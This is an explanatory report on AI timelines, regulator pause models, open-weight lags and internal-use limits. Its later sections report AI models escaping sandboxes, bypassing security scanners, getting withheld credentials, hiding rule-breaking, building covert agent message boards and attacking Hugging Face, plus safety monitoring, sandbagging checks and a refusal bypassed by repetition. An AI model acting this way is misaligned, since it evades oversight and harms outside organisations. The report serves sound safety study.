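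The figure also refers to a gap between countries. A company deciding whether to hold back a release has to worry about its nearest competitor, which may be in the same country. A national government can slow all its companies at once, so Gan's regulator probably has more time than any single company would.

The other main inputs come from a worked example in the same post, whose numbers the group offered only as an illustration. In it, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which falls to around 40 per cent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan used these two percentages to infer the productivity of safety research. A 75 per cent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 over the whole period, and a 40 per cent chance to 0.511. Gan supposed that a twelve-month pause at the start produced the difference, and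 calculated that a month of ordinary safety research would then remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, an effect nobody has observed.

Gan then chose the ceiling so that a lab slowing down to stay under it would use exactly twelve months of lead. With a six-month lead, the same method would give a looser ceiling, and six months would be exactly enough. The scenario therefore cannot show that a year is long enough.

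Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 per cent. Using these lower figures does not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger.

### Choosing a rule before the facts are in

Gan compares six rules that a regulator could impose on a leading lab. The AI Futures Project proposed four of them, and Gan added the pause with safety research and the safety floor.

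| Rule | What the lab must do | What an inspector must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research at least fixed shares of its compute | How the lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Pause, serving customers only | Stop capability and safety research and use all compute for customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
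| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and move its compute to safety | That capability research has stopped and the freed compute really goes to safety |
| Older models for research | Use only models that are some months old to do AI research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety and leave capability research alone | How the lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
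| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard below a limit, slowing down when necessary | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The regulator has to choose among these before it knows how well safety research works, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of such research removes. A short delay adds a lot of safety if the research works well, but meeting the same ceiling could take years if it works badly. Rules that fix how a lab divides its compute make the dates predictable, but the level of danger then depends on how productive the research is. A ceiling controls the danger, but it uses up 25 months of lead if the research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either case, a regulator with only twelve months to spare would have to raise the ceiling or take longer than planned.

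Gan assumes that the regulator never learns how productive safety research is, which may make the problem harder than it would be in practice. A real regulator could review the first few months of safety research and change the rule. But it would need a way to measure progress, and in the scenario it could not wait long, because at full speed the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13. At that speed the lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three to cover the second, and three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

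In the policy that Gan works out most fully, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year and builds nothing stronger, then follows its original schedule twelve months late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so capability research that would have taken half the lab's compute takes an eighth after the delay, and the rest can go to safety. The lab can keep both promises this way if safety research works at least 69 per cent as well as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is an open question whether any policy would work.

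Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without selling access to their models. Over five years, customers lose only 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received. If the regulator could be sure that safety research works at least as well as Gan assumes, the lab could instead learn for seven and a half months and then serve customers with 39 per cent of its compute. The five-year loss would fall to about 4 per cent, though customers would still lose about half the value over the first two years.

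If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the lab spends longer running dangerous models. Restricting research to older models raises it by about 17 points, because it slows the lab most near the end. An early twelve-month pause still lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then spends less time at the dangerous levels. This holds only if taking each step faster does not make it more dangerous, and critics of pauses worry that it would.

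Gan tried ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors and the pause with safety research reduced the danger under all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling did best in some cases, with a reduction of 74 points, but in others it increased the danger by as much as 24 points.

The model also implies that a one-month pause for ordinary safety research helps most at the start and does more harm than good from about month 16. By then the AI system already in use is dangerous, and little development remains that the research could make safer.

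The AI Futures Project, by contrast, most wants to slow development late, when the risk is highest and more capable AIs can help with the safety work. Gan tested a version of this claim by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what the lab learns early no longer applies to the strongest models. The best time to begin a twelve-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 per cent to 27. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety methods developed on today's models will still work on much stronger ones.

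### How much AI speeds up AI research

The figure of 18 months of full-speed development is also a judgment, and it depends on how much faster research becomes when AI does more of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate this speedup for a future in which AI can do all the work of AI researchers. The simulation needs four inputs: how much this automation speeds up software progress at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel.

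If AI improving its own software does set off a rapid acceleration, the authors think there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from more computing hardware as well as better software, so growth in hardware would make the acceleration faster still.

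If progress ran at three times the usual speed, a capability a developer expected in twelve months would arrive in four. At ten times, it would arrive in about five weeks. But the same acceleration could lengthen the developer's lead. A leader that worked at triple speed for six months would make 18 months' worth of progress, putting it a further year ahead of a rival still working at the old rate. The leader would then have less time to set limits on internal use but more time to decide about release, unless the rival stole the model.

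In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors call the model "extremely basic" and say they have little faith in the specific numbers. The estimate of how far software can improve is particularly weak. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author said the estimate came from asking various people to guess, and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed.

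Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's present contribution to research is already enough to keep progress accelerating. They multiply three effects:

effect of research effort on algorithms × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If the product of these elasticities is 0.6, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, with the gains shrinking towards zero. If the product is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even if the company never adds staff or chips.

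To apply this test, the economists measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be growing stronger.

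That conclusion could easily change with better data. Published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold rate instead of the threefold one would roughly double the first of the three effects and, if the other two stayed the same, their product. In July, METR (2026) published a note in which two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

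Cunningham and colleagues' finding is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's because the economists estimate what AI contributes while people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen once people are no longer needed. Weak feedback also doesn't guarantee a long window, since the economists' test holds staff and compute constant and AI companies keep adding more of both. The paper also describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part holds it back. A spurt might end after a few months, but that could be long enough for AI to get ahead of a developer's limits.

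### When governments could no longer stop development

Governments may have a different window from companies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they all agreed that they should. Barnett, who works at MIRI, has in mind a plan under which states would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check that other states did the same.

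The plan could fail if governments lose track of the chips, developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, someone builds or releases such a model before the ban, or political obstacles block it. Barnett considers five of the fifteen developments almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible. A country that refuses inspections, for example, may change its mind later, but researchers cannot unlearn a better algorithm.

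Training the model is one of the nearly irreversible steps. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. For a government that wants such proof, the window for setting limits closes before the developer has to decide whether to release the model.

Barnett does not say when that will happen and thinks there is no clear point of no return. A rough calculation shows why a date would be hard to give. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and inspectors can find any group of more than 1,000. Training could escape detection once better algorithms had cut the compute needed a hundredfold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Hidden training would become possible in a little over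 four years at the slowest rate and in just over one year at the fastest.

Governments may not recognise the threshold until they have passed it, so Barnett, like Winter and Bullock, wants them to prepare now, for example by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. This argument applies equally in any year, so governments cannot use it to decide when to stop development. They would need less tracking and monitoring if they accepted less certainty than a verified worldwide limit on training would provide.

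### Whether outsiders would see the first sign

A government cannot respond to a capability it does not know exists. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend, for example, on the company or government intervention.

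Participants who expected secrecy most often said that a company would not want to help its competitors. Many also said that compute is scarce and that a company might gain more by using it for its own research than by serving customers. Those who expected release mostly thought that companies would need the money. One, a startup founder, said that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Several participants expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best model for themselves.

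The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would deploy such systems, and what risks and rules would follow. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25: seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three others from industry and two from nonprofits. They found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers. Claude, an AI model, sorted the answers into categories, and only one researcher identified the themes.

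The headline finding therefore reflects the opinions of ten people. The paper's abstract gives a larger number, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The interviews also took place before the escapes and restricted releases of 2026, which may have changed some interviewees' views.

If those ten are right, part of the window will pass before anyone outside the company knows it has opened. Any outside rule tied to a capability threshold would then depend on the company to report that its model had crossed that threshold. Participants disagreed about whether such "red lines" were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

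### Replacing assumptions with measurements

These estimates are not independent. Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, and Cunningham and colleagues build on earlier models by Davidson. Two of the papers may therefore agree only because they share an assumption. Running a model many times with slightly different inputs does not solve this problem if all the inputs come from the same few people's judgments.

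AI companies already hold some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between staff and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. Outsiders could then see whether checking was falling behind.

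The productivity of safety research will be harder to measure. A company can count the flaws that its researchers find and fix, but Gan's model requires estimates of how much each month of their work reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and how much of that protection will carry over to AI models that do not yet exist.

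## How long a lead has lasted in practice

Gan gave the leading lab twelve months before a rival caught up. Measurements from 2026 suggest shorter leads. The lead over the best open-weight models was roughly four to seven months, and on one hacking test Anthropic and OpenAI were a few weeks apart.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues also use. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. Epoch counted the time since that date as the lag for that day.

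The average lag depends on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

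The two tests can give different results for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When it came out on 20 April, it scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. By the looser one, it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because Kimi's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159.

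Four months is probably a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), and OpenAI's models improved by about that much in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a different index and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was by then well ahead of both.

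The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

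AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a web application, and also tested it in simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, from June, did as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the main simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results may slightly overstate their lag.

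Both organisations measured the age of the closed model that the newest open-weight model could match. A developer that has just trained a much stronger model needs to know how long others will take to match it, and that may take a different amount of time after a large jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will soon repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

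CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American institutes, also placed it significantly below the latest leading models. These results do not support Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter. In June he argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that freely available models had nearly closed the gap, so there was little point in arguing over who should have Mythos.

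The next contender was GLM-5.3, which its developer, Z.ai, announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 16 October estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking, a wider gap than the Axios headline suggests. The May estimate covered general ability rather than hacking, so the two estimates don't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind since then.

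### The second developer to pass the same test

AISI's main simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

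Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

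However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In a later AISI test, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better at this. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would get six or more of those by chance nearly one time in five.

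Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) has stronger evidence, because it combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Epoch estimated that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners in April was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people saw little difference between Anthropic and OpenAI because the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks they used were too easy to show a difference between the models.

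OpenAI matched an early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but GPT-5.5 did not match the version that Anthropic's partners received. Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months was too long for the 32-step test. It may have been closer for writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

### Mythos Preview by day

The table counts from the day Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff, a date given in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

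| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available for internal use |
| 42 | 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and a restricted release |
| 58 | 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 65 | 30 April | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 has completed the 32-step attack |
| 142 | 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by 27 July |
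| 171 | 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays publishing its weights |

Anthropic chose and arranged a restricted release in the 42 days before the announcement, while its staff were already using the model. The window for setting internal limits was different, because Anthropic needed those by day 0, when staff began using the model. It had already seen signs of unusual ability during training.

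From day 42 to day 58, Anthropic was far enough ahead that its decision not to sell the model generally also kept comparable hacking ability from the public. After that, anyone could use an OpenAI model with roughly the hacking ability of the early Mythos Preview, although OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and loosened them only for vetted defenders. Anthropic's restriction still kept the stronger April version out of general use.

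The 58 days from Anthropic's internal use of its own model to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 overstate the lead, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 in-house before releasing it. Measured between each company's first internal use, the lead was shorter, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 arrived 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and was still well below the leading models. Against attackers who relied on open-weight models, software makers therefore had more than three months to fix flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos Preview could exploit.

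### Limits that the developer's own models outgrow

A developer's own models also improve while its rivals are catching up. Researchers often track this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a reliability of 80 per cent. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both improved faster than that trend. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

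If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then after *L* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon is 1.9 times as long after four months and 3.2 times as long after seven. Suppose a company lets its agent work alone on tasks of up to two hours, the longest that the agent can do reliably and that the company's reviewers can check. By the time an open-weight model matches that agent, four to seven months later, the company's newest model could be doing tasks of four to six hours. The tasks would become too long for the reviewers to check before the company lost its lead. Even at the older doubling time of eight months, the tasks would have grown to about three or four hours.

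This applies to limits that depend on the length or difficulty of the work. Longer tasks do not make a sealed test machine less secure, though it may become less secure if the model gets better at breaking out.

These doubling times are uncertain. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not measure the upper limit of its ability. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. In later work AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months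 when any one model was dropped, which suggests that the trend up to then did not depend on a single release. AISI could not tell whether the two April models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should plan around this delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can restrict a capability to a few actors for long, since the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. But they get some warning, and can use the time to strengthen whatever the capability threatens. For hacking, this would mean fixing software and replacing old systems that can't be fixed.

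Her argument draws on *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which explains why the largest developers usually reach a capability first. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, training a model of a given ability costs less, so more developers can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. But the developers with the most compute benefit from the same improvements and can train a more capable model, which the paper calls the performance effect. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. Two years from now, a developer with $250 million could train that model, while one that still spends $1 billion could train a model that would cost $4 billion today.

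This pattern gives the rest of society a limited time to prepare for each new capability. It also means that a few large developers will see most new dangers first, so Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to test for such dangers and share what they find.

Falling compute requirements may not fully explain how fast others catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, and Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. Even at the fastest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, 60-fold a year, the compute needed would have fallen only about sevenfold in that time. Copying from stronger models might account for the difference, as might an error in the figure for GPT-5's compute, which Epoch labels speculative.

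AISI describes the lag much as Toner does, as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. When the lag ends, attackers get the capability with fewer safeguards and often at a lower price. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got around this. A full-length run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

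### Why the measured lags may mislead

A lead on benchmarks may matter less in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Epoch found a steep rise in serious flaws reported in real software by organisations with access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may be due to people searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

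A model that is months behind can still do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox web browser by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index, but the buffer for this kind of attack had already ended. Defenders therefore need to know when open-weight models will be good enough for a particular attack, which may be long before they match the best closed model.

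The lag may depend partly on the leader's own decisions. The Decoder suggested distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. This may be because developers can copy only the answers they can get, and closed companies restrict help with hacking. If so, a restricted release would protect the public during the developer's lead and also lengthen that lead. A lag measured when leading models were on general sale would then underestimate how long a restricted model stays ahead. The evidence is thin, since Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may simply have put less effort into hacking skills.

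A thief who copied the model's weights would have the capability at once, so a lead could be shorter than the published lags suggest. Those lags would not reflect the theft unless the thief released the model or publicly claimed to have it.

Unreleased models make a lead hard to measure, even for the company that holds it. Epoch notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is probably larger than its index shows. But the leading company's competitors may also be holding back models. On 7 April, 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic expected a lead of at least six months.

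## Limits on internal use: how soon problems were noticed

Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to check Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to its staff on 24 February 2026. OpenAI gave a limited group access to another unusually capable model and relied on monitoring. Both companies found serious problems only after people had started using the models. In other cases that year, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and the agents' developers took between a week and several months to find out.

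### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw such a large jump in ability that it worried that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, could do damage from inside the company's own systems. It therefore added a 24-hour review for the first time.

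For that day, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools and let only a small testing group work with it. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. In one check, a second AI model acted as an investigator and put Mythos Preview into difficult situations. The team repeated this check while suppressing signs inside the model that it recognised a test, in case it was behaving well only because it recognised one.

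Other checks covered how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down reasoning for a monitor to read. The team also reran a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents, and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

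The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which Anthropic's research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. The team had found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out.

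### What the review missed

Staff then used the model widely, often with more permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured machine and send a message to the researcher in charge. The researcher was in a park when an email arrived showing that the model had succeeded. The model had also posted details of its escape on obscure public websites without being asked.

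Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also published internal technical material and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases, they tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

According to Anthropic, the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use. The company had not known how much risk of this kind it was taking when it first let staff use the model. It gives several reasons why the review missed the behaviour. The automated investigator cannot easily simulate the very long sessions that worried Anthropic most. The worst behaviour is rare, so testers need many sessions to see it. A small testing group limits the damage a model can do, but tries it in fewer settings than a whole company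 would. The testers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

A rough calculation shows how much rarity matters. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's usual automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model. If a behaviour occurs in 1 session in 10,000, the audit has a 21 per cent chance of catching it, and testers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance. For a behaviour ten times rarer, they would need about 300,000. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. The real odds of catching these were probably better than those above, because a session contains many responses, the investigator deliberately provokes bad behaviour, and the review used an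 enlarged version of the audit. Even so, a small group cannot easily match the number and variety of sessions that a company's whole staff produces.

With a longer review, the same small group could have run more and longer sessions, but still not in the range of settings where the trouble appeared. Stix and colleagues' proposal to widen internal access in tiers would address this better, because each new team would add to the variety of settings while the rest of the company had no access. Anthropic still thinks its review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot.

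Anthropic's standard comparisons were also misleading in one respect. Even the early versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test of how the models tended to behave, but they posed more risk because they were more capable and because staff gave them more freedom, having found them so reliable. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A reviewer who asks only whether a new model behaves better than the last one may approve permissions that make it more dangerous.

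In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rates the overall risk from the model as very low, but higher than for any earlier model. It also admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It does not think these errors make the model a significant danger, but calls its standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

### OpenAI's long-running model

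OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in about May 2026 that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily suspended their access because the model had done things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

One example came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted test environment, something earlier models had given up on. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking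 entries cited it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries while another company was testing it on the same contest.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model bypassed the scanner and wrote openly that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that controls that check one action at a time can miss what a long series of actions is leading to.

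During the pause, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this one to do better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Users could now inspect the model's past actions more easily. To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. However, a rerun does not always produce the same misconduct. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks had passed without a serious evasion.

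OpenAI gives no dates for the first failure, the pause or the start of renewed access, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly it noticed the problem or how long the repairs took. Another developer would need those figures to plan a similar pause.

### Whether the pause supports iterative deployment

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should begin with limited access, watch the model closely and be ready to reduce access. Anthropic's experience supports the claim about tests, because a 24-hour review cannot show what a model will do on the third day of a task, however many copies the testers run at once.

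A critic could read the same events as a failure of containment. OpenAI used a model that its test environment could not contain, and learned this only when the model misbehaved. The public post did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo the other contestants' having seen it, and an hour of the same persistence might have done more damage elsewhere. The general danger was already known, since METR had warned in January 2025 that a model could act against its developer's wishes before release.

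OpenAI was also able to pause because, before anything went wrong, it had restricted who could use the model, was monitoring those users, and could withdraw their access. If it had opened the model to all its staff without monitoring, it would have learned about the same failures later, or perhaps never. The episode is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't support waiting for problems before setting any limits.

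The contest mistake was small enough to recover from, but even OpenAI did not apply its lessons to other tests fast enough. Weeks before 20 July, OpenAI had seen that a persistent model looks for ways out of its test environment and that a monitor has to follow whole sessions. Yet it still monitored models' reasoning mainly in coding by staff rather than in research tests. On the day it published its account of the pause, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of these research tests had attacked another company.

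### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents in training runs began in May to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, a use nobody had intended. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent both using this improvised message board and going online.

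On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have found the alert easy to discount because they would expect hacking activity during such a test. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

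Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face detected an attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that finally prompted an investigation came on 19 July and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

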